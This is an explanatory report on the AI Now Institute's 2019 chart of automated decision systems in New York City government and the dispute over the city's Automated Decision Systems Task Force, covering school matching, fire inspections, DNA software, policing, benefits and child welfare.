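# AI Now's 2019 list of automated decision systems used by US government agencies

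## What is the AI Now chart, and why was it made?

*Automated Decision Systems: Examples of Government Use Cases* is a chart of computer systems that help government agencies make decisions. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and was then at New York University, released it on April 11, 2019, and updated it that December. The chart covers New York City agencies and includes examples from other jurisdictions. It lists use cases, each of which is one system that one agency uses for one purpose. AI Now first published the chart a week after city officials told the New York City Council that they did not plan to produce their own list.

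An automated decision system, or ADS, is software or a process that automates, aids or replaces a human decision. This includes systems that give a score, prediction or recommendation to an official who uses it in making the final decision. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), agencies use such systems to allocate limited money and services, anticipate risks, reduce staff discretion and analyze more data than people could. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, edited the volume, known as the shadow report, with contributions from civil rights groups and researchers. It is the most detailed account of the events below, and many of its contributors had taken part in them as critics of the city.

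High school admission in New York is an everyday example. An algorithm matches students to schools based on the choices they submit. In 2019 a matching error led to false rejection notices for 144 students at one sought-after school, according to AI Now's comments in its *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). Families who suspected a mistake could not appeal on that ground, because the education department considered appeals only for a few preset reasons, such as medical hardship.

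### From source code to a task force

New York City almost had to publish a list of its systems. On August 24, 2017, James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's Committee on Technology and was in his last term, introduced a bill, Int. 1696. It would have made agencies publish the source code (the text of the program) for algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would also have had to run data sets from members of the public through the algorithms and return the results, according to the official summary that the programmer Harihareswara (2017) quoted. This second requirement was probably more useful for people who cannot read code, since they could have changed one detail in the data and seen whether the result changed. Richardson wrote that Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the outcomes of these systems.

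Two weeks after the bill appeared, ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that the city medical examiner's office had analyzed difficult DNA samples with its own flawed algorithm, and that the results had been used in thousands of prosecutions. The committee's hearing on October 16 overflowed the room, and most of the public comments favored the bill. City officials doubted that they could carry it out as written. They also warned that publication would make the city's technical systems less secure, and that people who understood how a system allocated services might game it. According to Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017), Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, called the bill "unworkable" because it could force the release of confidential and proprietary information. *Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (Greyerbiehl, 2020)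 traced the bill's amendment to another worry inside the administration, that publishing source code would conflict with the city's vendor contracts.

The Council considered several drafts during October and November. One addressed the objections to publishing code but still required a good deal of disclosure. It required the mayor to publish a list of every ADS that city agencies used, describing each system's purpose and the decisions it made or assisted. The mayor also had to provide either a plan for where and how to release technical information or a detailed statement of the legal or other obstacles to releasing it. The draft also created a task force to make recommendations. If it had passed, the city would have produced an official and complete version of the list that AI Now later tried to assemble from outside.

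On December 7, 2017, the committee took up an amended bill that dropped every disclosure requirement and kept only the task force. The Council approved this version four days later, 47 to 0. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018. By deleting the requirements, the Council may have decided that the city need not list its systems at all, or it may have left the listing to the task force. Richardson favored the second reading because no city official had said at the time that a list of existing systems was outside the task force's mandate. The officials' silence is weak evidence of what the Council intended, but it helps explain why the task force's outside members arrived expecting to see a list.

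The text of the law, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), defines an ADS as a computerized implementation of an algorithm that makes decisions or assists in making them. An "agency" system is one that an agency uses for decisions about rules, policies or actions that affect the public. Within 18 months of its creation, the task force had to make recommendations on six matters:

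1. criteria for deciding which agency systems its other proposals should cover;
2. a procedure through which people could request and receive an explanation of a decision that an agency reached with the help of an ADS and that affected them;
3. a procedure for the city to determine whether a system has a disproportionate impact on people by age, race, religion, gender, disability, citizenship status or another protected characteristic;
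4. a procedure for cases in which a system with such an impact harms someone;
5. a process for giving the public enough information about each system to assess how it functions and how the city uses it, including technical information "where appropriate";
6. the feasibility of archiving the systems and their data.

A process for informing the public about each system requires knowing which systems exist, but Local Law 49 gave the members no power to find out. The law also exempted information from disclosure if releasing it would break other laws, interfere with police investigations or operations, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. The city was free to ignore the members' recommendations.

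De Blasio announced the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force on May 16, 2018. Its job was to develop a process for reviewing such systems "through the lens of equity, fairness and accountability" (New York City Office of the Mayor, *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems*, 2018). Its members included city officials and outside experts, and Jeff Thamkittikasem, director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, was its chair by the 2019 hearing.

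AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker was a member of the Task Force. Several AI Now staff members had signed a letter in January 2018 advising the mayor on whom to appoint, and Richardson had testified at the 2017 hearing on Vacca's bill while working for the New York Civil Liberties Union. The institute had already collected cases for its October 2018 *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit*, which gave legal and policy advocates summaries of algorithmic systems then in government use.

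### The hearing of April 4, 2019

By the spring of 2019 the Task Force had used more than half of its time and had held no public meeting. On March 1 a coalition of advocates and researchers wrote to it to complain about the lack of progress and public engagement. On March 26 the city's comptroller, its chief financial officer, wrote to the chairs asking for information about eight types of ADS in city agencies. The Council's Committee on Technology then called the chairs in for an update on April 4.

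Thamkittikasem's testimony showed that the city did not plan to list the systems its agencies used, for the Task Force or the public. The chairs instead intended to develop criteria for what counts as an ADS. Under questioning, they conceded that the Task Force had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any of the city's systems, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked to review them.

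Two of those members testified against the city's approach at the same hearing: Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Solon Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research and taught at Cornell. "To date, the City has not identified even a single system," they wrote in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019). They argued that a report built on hypothetical examples would stay abstract and that agencies could not apply it. The day before the hearing, after many requests, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples, but it gave no date.

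The two members also said that the Task Force had tried to get around the problem by developing "ADS Cards", forms that would ask a system's developers and operators for specific details about it. The idea came from academic work on standard documentation for data sets and machine-learning models. At the start of 2019 the city had the Task Force abandon the cards, and the two members said the reasons were still unclear to them. They asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to amend the law to give members legal authority to request them. They were also willing to accept a later deadline if collecting the information took longer.

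Other witnesses made the same point. Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who had taken part in the Task Force during 2018 and then left, said members had pushed throughout to learn which systems the city already used, "but the Mayor's office has refused." *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (Cahn and O'Sullivan, 2019) called for a comprehensive list, with enough background to show how each system affected New Yorkers. Janet Haven and Andrew Selbst of the research institute Data & Society made a more modest request in *Open Algorithms Law* (Haven and Selbst, 2019), asking the Council for oversight that would secure access to details of the systems "in use by specific agencies."

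The city had several reasons for holding back. Officials said the law was so broad that it could cover even calculators, as The Verge's *New York City’s algorithm task force is fracturing* reported on April 15. The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) similarly noted that an employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula and looks at the total might, on a literal reading, be using an automated decision system (ADS). Representatives of the mayor's office had also said that compiling a list would be "too exhaustive", according to a press article that Low (2019) reposted in April. Officials also cited privacy and security, and some Task Force members doubted whether the law and the city's obligations to vendors would allow agencies to show them examples.

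An agency can't finish a complete list while people dispute what belongs on it, and compiling one would take a lot of work. These are much weaker reasons for naming no system at all, since an agency can identify a clear case without settling the unclear ones. Privacy and security are stronger objections, especially for police systems. But a system's name and purpose usually reveal far less than its code or data would, and the city had already made available a library of code from its own data analytics office. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that the concerns were real but denied that they could serve as "blanket reasons". They argued that members could only work out where secrecy was justified if they knew the basic facts about actual systems and the specific worry in each case. Soon afterward, Thamkittikasem told The Verge that he hoped to have examples from the transportation and education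 departments within a couple of weeks. The Task Force did review four agency examples before it finished, so the obstacles could be overcome in at least some cases.

### The release of the chart

AI Now published its chart on April 11, seven days after the hearing. It drew the New York cases from media reports and other public documents, and added known examples from other places. The Verge described the New York entries as "publicly acknowledged examples", among them systems for assigning students to schools, funding neighborhood fire departments and prioritizing building inspections. This approach avoided the city's objections because AI Now could list cases without settling exactly which systems the definition covered, and it disclosed only what was already public. However, the chart could not include systems that no reporter, court or agency had mentioned publicly.

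AI Now hoped the chart would give the public "some foundational information" ahead of the Task Force's forums and community meetings, Richardson wrote. The first forum took place at New York Law School on April 30 and the second on May 30, with smaller neighborhood sessions planned for the summer. Residents could comment at the forums, but the city had not told them which systems they might comment on. Whittaker sat on the Task Force, but the chart was not a Task Force document, and the Task Force did not commission it. MuckRock, a news site that files public-records requests, called it AI Now's "own list" in *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*.

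That spring, the coalition that had been writing to the Task Force also used the chart to brief potential allies, including groups whose main concern was not technology. Its members shared the chart, which organized New York examples by issue, along with AI Now's 2018 toolkit. A group that worked on housing or schools could look up its own field without first learning the vocabulary of algorithms.

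The updated chart accompanied the shadow report, which AI Now published on December 4, 2019, about two weeks after de Blasio released the Task Force's final report. Richardson listed the chart in the supplementary materials as "ADS Use Chart (December 2019)", along with hearing transcripts, the advocates' letters and other records that were hard to find elsewhere. The coalition also planned to hold a public education event at Riverside Church in Manhattan on December 7, and had invited the Task Force's members.

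## Which systems does the chart list, sector by sector?

The chart covers much of what a city government does, from assigning school places to fighting fires, investigating crime and paying benefits. The entries below come from descriptions by journalists, a legal writer and AI Now staff rather than from the chart itself, so they don't show its exact wording or full length.

The AI Now Institute's October 2018 toolkit was more introductory than the chart. It contained summaries of systems, explanations of basic concepts, an overview of research and resources for advocates who wanted to find out where governments used algorithms.

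In an article reposted as *New York City Can't Understand Its Own Black Box Algorithm* (Low, 2019), Rebecca Heilweil of Vox credited AI Now with flagging three examples beyond the three entries that The Verge named. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021), by a Columbia law student at the time, has the longest list. It names eleven uses of algorithms and cites the chart, under the slightly different title *Automated Decision Systems: Known New York City Use Cases*, as evidence that all of them existed in New York City.

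There is no firm count of the entries. Ten days after the chart came out, Vogt reported in *When Algorithms Control Justice, Who Can Check The Math?* (2019) that New York City agencies used "more than 30" automated decision systems. Vogt credited AI Now with several examples but not with that number, which may or may not come from the chart. Curbed's *New York City’s AI task force stalls* (2019) called AI Now's list far from exhaustive.

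| Sector | Use | Who links it to AI Now or the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Assigning students to schools | The Verge, Bunnell |
| Education | Evaluating teachers | Low |
| Fire | Funding neighborhood fire departments | The Verge |
| Fire | Prioritizing building inspections | The Verge, Bunnell |
| Housing | Predicting which landlords will harass tenants | Low |
| Housing | Allocating housing to homeless people | Bunnell |
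| Criminal justice | Analyzing DNA | Low |
| Criminal justice | Predictive policing, face recognition, court decisions | Bunnell |
| Child welfare | Assessing possible neglect | Bunnell, Vogt |
| Benefits | Determining Medicaid eligibility | Bunnell, Vogt |
| Benefits | Detecting abuse of benefits | Vogt |
| Benefits | Ending food subsidies | Bunnell |
| Health | Estimating risks from infectious disease | Bunnell |
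| Immigration | Identifying people to investigate or deport | Bunnell |

The sector names in the table may not be the chart's own. Bunnell also gave a separate source for each use, but some of these sources describe a type of system rather than New York's version of it. For example, Bunnell's source for the courts was ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores, which examined Broward County, Florida. In such cases, the chart is Bunnell's only evidence that New York had a system of that type.

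### Schools

For high school admission, the Department of Education collects each student's ranking of schools and a ranking of students for each school. An algorithm matches each student to one school, and the department offers the student a place there. The algorithm uses deferred acceptance, in which a school holds an application provisionally and drops it if a student who ranks higher there applies later.

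Suppose that three students, Ana, Ben and Cy, apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one seat each. Their rankings are as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | X | Z | Y |
| Cy | Y | X | Z |
| School X | Cy | Ben | Ana |
| School Y | Ana | Cy | Ben |

School Z's ranking makes no difference, because only one student ever applies there. The matching takes four rounds:

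1. Ana and Ben apply to X, and Cy applies to Y. X ranks Ben above Ana, so it holds Ben's application and rejects Ana's. Y holds Cy's.
2. Ana applies to Y, which ranks Ana first. Y holds Ana's application and drops Cy's.
3. Cy applies to X, which ranks Cy first. X holds Cy's application and drops Ben's.
4. Ben applies to Z, which has a free seat. Every student now has a school, so the places become final: Ana at Y, Ben at Z and Cy at X.

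Nobody gets a first choice, and Ana and Cy would both be happier if they traded places. The algorithm rules out the trade because it would put Ana at X, and X ranks Ben higher. Ben also prefers X to Z, so Ben could fairly object to losing the seat to Ana. Deferred acceptance prevents this kind of complaint, even when that means fewer students get their first choice.

Provisional acceptances also matter because, if first acceptances were final, Ben would keep X and Cy would keep Y after the first round. Ana would end up at Z, even though Y ranked Ana first. Ana would have done better to list Y first and hide the preference for X. Deferred acceptance removes this incentive, as long as students can list every school they would accept.

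A correct algorithm can still produce a wrong result if its data is wrong. If someone accidentally left Ana off school Y's list, Ana would go to Z, Ben would keep X and Cy would keep Y. That mistake would change all three placements, and only Ana would have a reason to complain.

The 144 students who were wrongly told in 2019 that they had been rejected had applied to the Lab School for Collaborative Studies in New York. Chalkbeat reported on April 9, two days before AI Now released its chart, that the students had learned the school had accepted them. AI Now describes the problem as a matching error, which leaves unclear whether the algorithm, the data or the notices were at fault. In the shadow report, Richardson used the case to argue that students should be able to appeal when they suspect a system error.

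Whether the matching discriminates is harder to establish. *New York City's AI task force stalls* states flatly that the city's matching algorithms have favored white students. Richardson was more careful, noting that the city published the demographics of enrolled students but not the data needed to compare who applied to a school with who got in. To make that comparison, researchers would need the students' choices and the resulting matches. They would then still have to separate the effect of the matching rule from that of the rankings it uses. In the example, the algorithm uses no information about race, but if X ranked students on something that varies with race, the match would reproduce that pattern. If the department could not publish the data without exposing students' identities, Richardson wanted it to give the data to an independent evaluator and publish the findings.

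The chart also lists teacher evaluation under education. These systems typically compare students' test scores with the scores that a statistical model predicts for similar students. The difference becomes a score for the teacher, which counts toward an official rating. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2024), a law review article, uses teacher evaluation and police databases of suspected gang members as its two main cases.

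Sheri Lederman, a teacher on Long Island, challenged her state evaluation score after it fell from 14 to 1 out of 20 in a year, although her students had done about as well on their tests as the previous class. In May 2016 a state judge threw out the rating as "arbitrary" and "capricious", the legal terms for an official decision without a sound basis, but did not strike down the scoring system as a whole. Richardson cited the case as part of a public backlash against New York City agencies, but Lederman worked outside the city and was challenging a state score. The ruling is good evidence that such a score can be unsound in an individual teacher's case, but much weaker evidence about the city's conduct.

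### Fire protection and housing

The Fire Department uses a tool called FireCast to decide which buildings to inspect first. FireCast combines data from five city agencies and analyzes about 60 risk factors to predict which buildings are most vulnerable to fire. A building that it wrongly ranks low may wait longer for an inspection.

The funding of neighborhood fire departments has a more troubled history. In the 1970s the city used models from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to help decide which fire stations to close. Richardson's shadow report blames the models for widespread fires in the South Bronx and elsewhere, and *New York City’s AI task force stalls* adds that the closures mainly harmed low-income Black and Latino neighborhoods. The shadow report cites a video interview involving Rodrick Wallace, who also contributed to the report. This is thin evidence that the models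 triggered the fires, since officials chose to close the stations and the lack of a nearby station is only one reason a fire spreads.

The shadow report objects more specifically to what the department measures. After the backlash, the department made modeled travel time its main planning statistic. The model estimates how long a fire engine would take to reach a neighborhood, and the department uses these estimates to decide where to put crews and equipment. Richardson accepted that actual response times can help in planning ambulance services but argued that fire planning should rely on damage and injuries. A fire may do far more harm in one neighborhood than in another with the same travel time because their buildings can be very different.

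In housing, AI Now lists a system that predicts which landlords are likely to harass their tenants. Unlike most entries, it directs the city's suspicion at people with power over others. Low's repost describes the prediction but not the responsible agency, the data or what officials do when the system flags a landlord. Those details matter because penalizing a landlord would require much stronger evidence than offering help to tenants, which carries little risk if the prediction is wrong.

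Bunnell also listed the allocation of public housing to homeless people. Such a system ranks applicants because there are too few homes, so moving one person up the list moves someone else down. In the shadow report, Richardson raised a separate concern about the New York City Housing Authority, writing that public housing authorities were starting to use commercial systems, such as Yardi, to screen tenants, run voucher programs and handle maintenance requests. The warning was about a national trend and does not establish that New York's authority had bought such a system.

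### Police, courts and DNA

Of the chart's entries, the medical examiner's DNA software has the clearest record of a dispute. Laboratories often receive samples that contain DNA from several people. The software compared such a sample with a suspect's DNA and calculated how much more likely the result would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had. Prosecutors could present that figure as evidence.

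These figures are easy to misread. If the ratio is 1,000 and any of 10,000 people was equally likely to have left the DNA before the test, the result raises the probability that the suspect left it from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. An error in the software could therefore mislead a jury that already has trouble interpreting a correct result.

In one handgun possession case, a judge let an expert for the defense review the code. Vogt reported that the expert concluded the program's correctness "should be seriously questioned." Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before hearings on its admissibility, so the court never tested the expert's criticism at those hearings. The defendant pleaded guilty to unlawful possession. The laboratory phased out the software months later, and a court has since overturned at least one conviction that relied on it. If the chart's DNA entry refers to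 this program, the chart lists software that the city had already retired.

The expert could at least examine the code, which the city owned. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor who had represented ProPublica when it sought access to the code, told Vogt that this was unusual because governments increasingly buy systems from vendors that demand secrecy. The AI Now Institute (2019) made a similar complaint to the Task Force, adding that there was often no evidence that legitimate inspection would harm a vendor's competitive position.

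Predictive policing uses past data to estimate where crime is likely to happen, and commanders use the estimates to decide where to send officers. In 2015 the New York Police Department tested HunchLab, a product of the software company Azavea, for 45 days. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication about city data, HunchLab's estimates were based on past crime and the distance to places such as bars and bus stops. The department also tried other companies' products, adopted none, and used what it learned to design its own system, which a list of purchased software would have left out.

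The main objection to these systems is that their crime data records where officers made arrests, which depends partly on where the department sent them. Richardson cited decades of research showing that Black and Latino people are more likely than white people to be arrested for the same conduct. A system that treats arrests as a neutral measure of crime can send more officers to the same neighborhoods, where they will make more arrests. Data on bars and bus stops may dilute this effect but may not remove it.

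Bunnell's evidence for face recognition is unusually direct because it comes from the police department's own question-and-answer web page on the subject. The software compares a face in an image with stored photographs and returns possible matches for investigators to follow up. The shadow report noted that a match can affect a defendant even if prosecutors never show it to a jury, because it may have led the police to that person.

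In the courts, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency provides a risk assessment that recommends whether to release defendants before trial, and the judge makes the decision. Such tools generally rely on records of past arrests, charges and convictions. The agency and the mayor's criminal justice office began redesigning the assessment in 2017. During the redesign, the state ended cash bail and pretrial detention for most cases and limited the disparate impact that such tools could have. Richardson therefore asked the city to show that the new version complied with the law before using it.

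The shadow report also described assessments in the city's jails. The Department of Correction used criminal justice data, which could include officials' subjective judgments about gang membership, to decide who could join programs such as literacy classes and a nursery for new mothers. Richardson objected that the assessments measured how dangerous a person seemed, although the programs were meant to meet a need. The report does not identify these assessments as a chart entry, but Vogt's list of city systems included one for inmates' risk of reoffending.

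### Families, benefits and health

Sources disagree about New York's use of automation in child welfare. Vogt, citing AI Now, wrote that the city relied on automation to evaluate possible neglect, and Bunnell cited the chart for a similar claim. But in December 2019 the shadow report still recommended that the Administration for Children's Services, the city's child welfare agency, study other places before trying any predictive tool. It also referred to systems that the agency "will be or are currently" using. AI Now's experts apparently could not tell how far the agency had gone, so the chart's entry is weak evidence that a score was already influencing decisions about families.

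Richardson reported that the agency had removed 1,854 children from their homes without prior court authorization in fiscal year 2018, and that courts had not approved at least 20 percent of those removals. A tool trained on records of such removals could repeat decisions that judges had rejected. The shadow report recommended that the agency never remove a child solely because of a score and that it tell families what results any tool had produced about them.

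The shadow report referred readers to the chart for examples elsewhere and mentioned agencies in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Florida. Illinois had dropped a system that, according to the report, wrongly assessed most children and missed some who later died. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool in August 2016 and revised it in December 2018, and its success was still debated.

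The benefits entries are hard to separate. Vogt listed determining Medicaid eligibility and detecting benefits abuse as separate tasks, but Bunnell supported the Medicaid claim with a *New York Times* article whose headline is about fighting benefits fraud, so both sources may be describing one system. The difference matters to the person affected because an eligibility decision can deny coverage immediately, while a fraud warning should lead to an investigation first.

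An article in The Intercept describes an algorithm that removes small businesses from the food stamp program over alleged fraud. Bunnell cites the article for the claim that algorithms determine "whose food subsidies will be terminated", which sounds like a decision about families. Losing a local shop can make it harder for people to use their benefits, but it does not end them.

For public health, Bunnell cited a study of hepatitis C care in New York City to support the claim that systems estimate the danger from individuals at risk of infection. The study tracks a "care cascade", the number of people who reach each stage from diagnosis to treatment. Officials could use such figures to plan services without making decisions about individual patients, so this entry is a borderline ADS. Richardson also asked the city's health department to disclose whether it used social media data to monitor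 disease, as Chicago had done with Twitter posts about food poisoning.

Bunnell's last example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. The source is a report on the New York Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit challenging changes to the agency's risk assessment algorithm. ICE operates in New York City but does not answer to the mayor, so its systems were outside the Task Force's mandate.

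## What part did the chart play in the Task Force dispute?

In 2019, critics of the Task Force used the chart mainly as proof that someone could name the city's systems. On April 15, four days after the chart's release, The Verge reported that a full list might never appear but that experts had already identified many systems, citing AI Now's examples. Stoyanovich told the site that if the city offered no examples, "there was really no point in forming the task force at all."

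On April 26, Peter Koo, who now chaired the Council's Committee on Technology, sent Thamkittikasem a six-page letter of questions, which the AI Now Institute later reprinted in its compilation of comments. Koo noted that advocates had already published lists and cited the chart, which covered child welfare, criminal justice, education, fire, housing, public benefits and public health. He asked whether the city would provide its own list "even when not expressly required to do so". Koo maintained that Local Law 49 required the Task Force to review systems in use, but did not claim that it required the city to publish a list. Thamkittikasem replied on May 22, and the Task Force never published a list.

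Before the chart existed, the comptroller, who audits city agencies, had made a similar request to officials in the March letter. Richardson's timeline includes the letter but does not list the eight types of ADS the comptroller asked about or mention a reply. The chart contributed by giving examples to people who had no auditing power.

In written testimony on June 17, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organization, cited the chart as evidence that the police department had adopted or considered license plate readers, face recognition, predictive policing and social media monitoring. LDF warned that the chart was probably incomplete because the department routinely concealed such systems, and it asked the Task Force to recommend that the police publish their own list. LDF was the only advocacy group to cite the chart in the spring comments AI Now compiled,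 though the Brennan Center for Justice and the Legal Aid Society also named systems in theirs.

The advocates' coalition used the chart to brief potential allies, and MuckRock used it to file public-records requests about the listed systems. Those requests could turn up details missing from the chart, which AI Now had compiled from public sources.

### Calculators, spreadsheets and risk scores

Participants in the Task Force's meetings had stressed the need for an inventory, according to Better Cities' *Five cities, five different approaches to algorithms in government*, but the group first tried to define an ADS. It started in the summer of 2018 and was still arguing about the definition the following spring.

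The coalition had offered an answer to the officials' complaint about calculators more than seven months before the April hearing at which the officials made it. Its letter of August 17, 2018, proposed defining an ADS as any "software, system, or process that aims to aid or replace human decision making." It added that such systems can include analyses that produce scores, predictions, classifications or recommendations, which agencies then use in decisions that affect human welfare. The coalition gave "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae" as an example of something to exclude. It also proposed that each agency keep a public archive of the systems that the rules covered and those it had excluded, with its reasons, and that members of the public be able to challenge an exclusion.

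In May 2019, the Task Force published a checklist for deciding whether a tool was an ADS. It kept Local Law 49's definition, which covers any computerized algorithm that makes or helps make decisions. The law's narrower category, *agency* ADS, adds a test of public impact.

Three cases show how the definitions differ:

- An employee uses a spreadsheet formula to add up last month's orders of printer paper, then decides how much to buy.
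- An employee uses a spreadsheet formula that weights several factors to determine who qualifies for a benefit, a possibility that MuckRock raised.
- A probation officer uses a risk score to recommend a sentence for a young person. The Legal Aid Society told the Task Force that the city's Department of Probation had such a tool. A Canadian team had built it from Canadian data, and officers could depart from its result by only one step.

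| Case | ADS under the checklist's definition? | Agency ADS under the law? | ADS under the coalition's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper orders | Yes, read literally | No, because the public is unaffected | Yes, but the agency could exclude it |
| Benefits formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probation score | Yes, if a computer calculates it | Yes, if a computer calculates it | Yes, even if an officer works it out on paper |

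The coalition's wording is therefore slightly broader than the law's, and would not have solved the officials' problem by itself. The exclusion procedure helps more, because it lets an agency openly set trivial tools aside. The law's own test of public impact also excludes some trivial tools, but it could still cover a simple count of pothole complaints if the count helps decide which street the city repairs first. Both definitions cover a computerized risk score.

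LDF, by contrast, objected that the checklist's definition was too limited, although it gave no example of a system that the wording would miss. It urged the Task Force to adopt the coalition's version. Whittaker later wrote that outside members had repeatedly argued for a broad definition and for using a system's context and purpose to decide whether it qualified. On that view, it made sense to include spreadsheets, because a formula that decides who gets benefits can do as much harm as more sophisticated software.

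Officials' other objections concerned privacy and security. The coalition had proposed listing every system publicly but letting an agency withhold some technical details if it explained why. Koo asked in the letter whether the Task Force had considered removing identifying information from data, as the city's analytics office did. These proposals would not settle every case, since even the existence of a police tool might be sensitive.

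### The forums and AI Now's comments

AI Now had prepared the chart for the Task Force's public forums, but the format of the first one, on April 30, left little opportunity to use it. Invited experts spoke for the first two hours, and only Task Force members could question them. The final hour was for the public. According to Richardson, nobody had signed up to comment, so coalition members used the time to ask questions, including whether the final report would include actual New York systems. Task Force members from outside government replied that they were still in dispute with the city over access to information. The chairs then ended the session 30 minutes early without explanation.

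The coalition came to the May 30 forum with prepared questions, and twelve members of the public spoke. The chairs presented the new checklist, but other Task Force members said they had not agreed on it. Cahn repeated the call for a list of active systems and said the Task Force could not make meaningful recommendations without one. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center said it was hard to get information by other means. The center had sued the police department for records about predictive policing and won a court order after a little over a year, then waited almost another year for the department to hand over some of the documents.

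Two tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex, spoke about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance. A Task Force chair and a member met the tenants' association in June, but the Task Force had no mandate to deal with a private landlord's system. LDF reported that speakers at both forums had asked how residents could comment usefully without basic information about the systems agencies used, and that one Task Force member had agreed. The chart could have supplied some of that information, but Richardson's account of the forums does not mention anyone using it there.

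Accounts of the later community meetings differ, partly because each side counted different things. The Task Force counted six sessions, including the meeting with the tenants and two at a youth event. Richardson listed the tenants' meeting separately and counted three community meetings, in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx, none of which the Task Force had advertised on its website. The Task Force learned from these sessions that people talked most productively about ADS when the topic was a policy area close to their own lives, and AI Now had organized its chart by policy area.

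AI Now's own written comments, dated June 2019, did not cite the chart. AI Now began by asking what systems were in use, which agencies used them and whom they affected. The chairs had described the coming report as the first step in a process lasting several years, and AI Now argued that it was unjust to make New Yorkers wait that long to learn about systems that might already affect them. It wanted the report to explain how the city would inform people about uses that posed great risks to their civil rights, and to set out interim procedures for dealing with harm.

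The comments also asked the Task Force to:

- build on the coalition's earlier recommendations and on new laws elsewhere, such as an Idaho law that barred vendors of pretrial risk assessments from claiming trade secrecy;
- require agencies to publish the data that researchers needed to test systems for bias, or to explain publicly why they would not;
- tell agencies how to answer public-records requests about ADS, since some had claimed not to understand technology they were using;
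- recommend that agencies document where a system's data came from and what decisions its designers made.

### The final report

By autumn the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force had collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. The report that de Blasio released on November 19 included the ones its members could agree on. Its central proposal was a new office to guide agencies in developing and using ADS, and de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer the same day. The Task Force also recommended that the city educate the public about ADS, open an online portal for questions about particular decisions, and check important systems for disproportionate harm to protected groups.

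The members never agreed on a new definition. Instead, they proposed that agencies rank their systems by priority, using questions such as how complex a tool is, whether it uses personal information and how seriously it could affect someone's liberty or finances. Agencies would report certain information about the highest-priority systems to the new office. The office would publish it where law and security allowed, and later publish information about other systems too.

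Under this approach, the paper-order total would rank near the bottom and the probation score near the top. But the Task Force set no weights or cutoffs, so two agencies could rank the same tool differently. The judge's power to override a probation officer's recommendation might also lower the score's priority, because existing review was one of the factors to consider. Even so, ranking weakened the case for waiting, because an agency could publish its most consequential systems while people still argued about the trivial ones, much as AI Now had urged in June.

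The Task Force reached agreement by making its recommendations weaker and less detailed. Some members wanted the new office to have enforcement powers, and some wanted agencies to report detailed facts about each system, including why they used it and any evaluations. Others disagreed, so neither proposal became a recommendation. The report referred residents to the existing Freedom of Information Law and suggested better contact points, but did not address AI Now's complaint that agencies were obstructing requests under that law.

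The report contains no list of city systems. The only software it names as in everyday use at city agencies is Microsoft Excel. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which had contributed to the shadow report, repeated the criticism in testimony the following January, complaining that the Task Force had given New Yorkers "little information on the actual use of ADS" (NYCLU 2020).

### What the agencies showed the Task Force

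City spokesperson Laura Feyer gave MuckRock a more favorable account. She said the Task Force had reviewed specific examples in transportation, policing, education and emergency management, and that its report reflected "an overwhelming consensus" on the main recommendations. The report mentions four examples from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, so "emergency management" probably refers to the fire department. The Task Force reviewed them after developing a procedure for legal clearance, but it did not name or describe the systems.

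Richardson wrote in the shadow report that members had repeatedly requested information but that many agencies "resisted cooperating or only provided selective information about one system." Her account and the city's would both be true if four departments each showed the members one system as an example and most agencies provided nothing. None of the four examples came from the agencies for child welfare and social services or the mayor's criminal justice office, where a bad decision can lead to someone losing a child, an income or their freedom. All of these agencies had representatives on the Task Force.

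Richardson bases the charge of resistance on The Verge's April article and a September opinion piece by Cahn, who had stopped taking part in the Task Force after 2018. Both predate the final report, so neither can show what agencies provided in the last weeks. But Whittaker, who remained a member to the end, endorsed the shadow report, which gives its account some support from inside the group. The city could have settled the matter by describing the four examples.

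No source shows the chart changed the Task Force's report. The Task Force thanked AI Now for its comments but did not mention the chart. Three of the four examples came from fields the chart covered, but that is weak evidence of influence because schools, police and fire are obvious places to look. The fourth, transportation, was not among the fields Koo listed from the chart. On April 4, a week before AI Now published the chart, Stoyanovich and Barocas had testified that the city was suggesting it might provide two examples.

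A link between the chart and the Council is more plausible. On November 26, a week after the Task Force's report came out, Koo introduced a bill to make the city report every year on the systems its agencies used. Koo had cited the chart in April when asking for such a list, but the Council had already considered requiring one in 2017.

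## How complete was the chart, judged by later official lists?

De Blasio had ordered more limited disclosure before Koo introduced the reporting bill. Executive Order 50 of November 19, 2019, required the new algorithms officer to identify the most important tools, get agencies to report on them, publish "certain information" about them and handle complaints from people who believed a tool had harmed them. The order barred any disclosure that would break other laws, interfere with an investigation or compromise public safety. Human Rights Watch pointed out in December that law enforcement's investigative tools were exempt from the new oversight.

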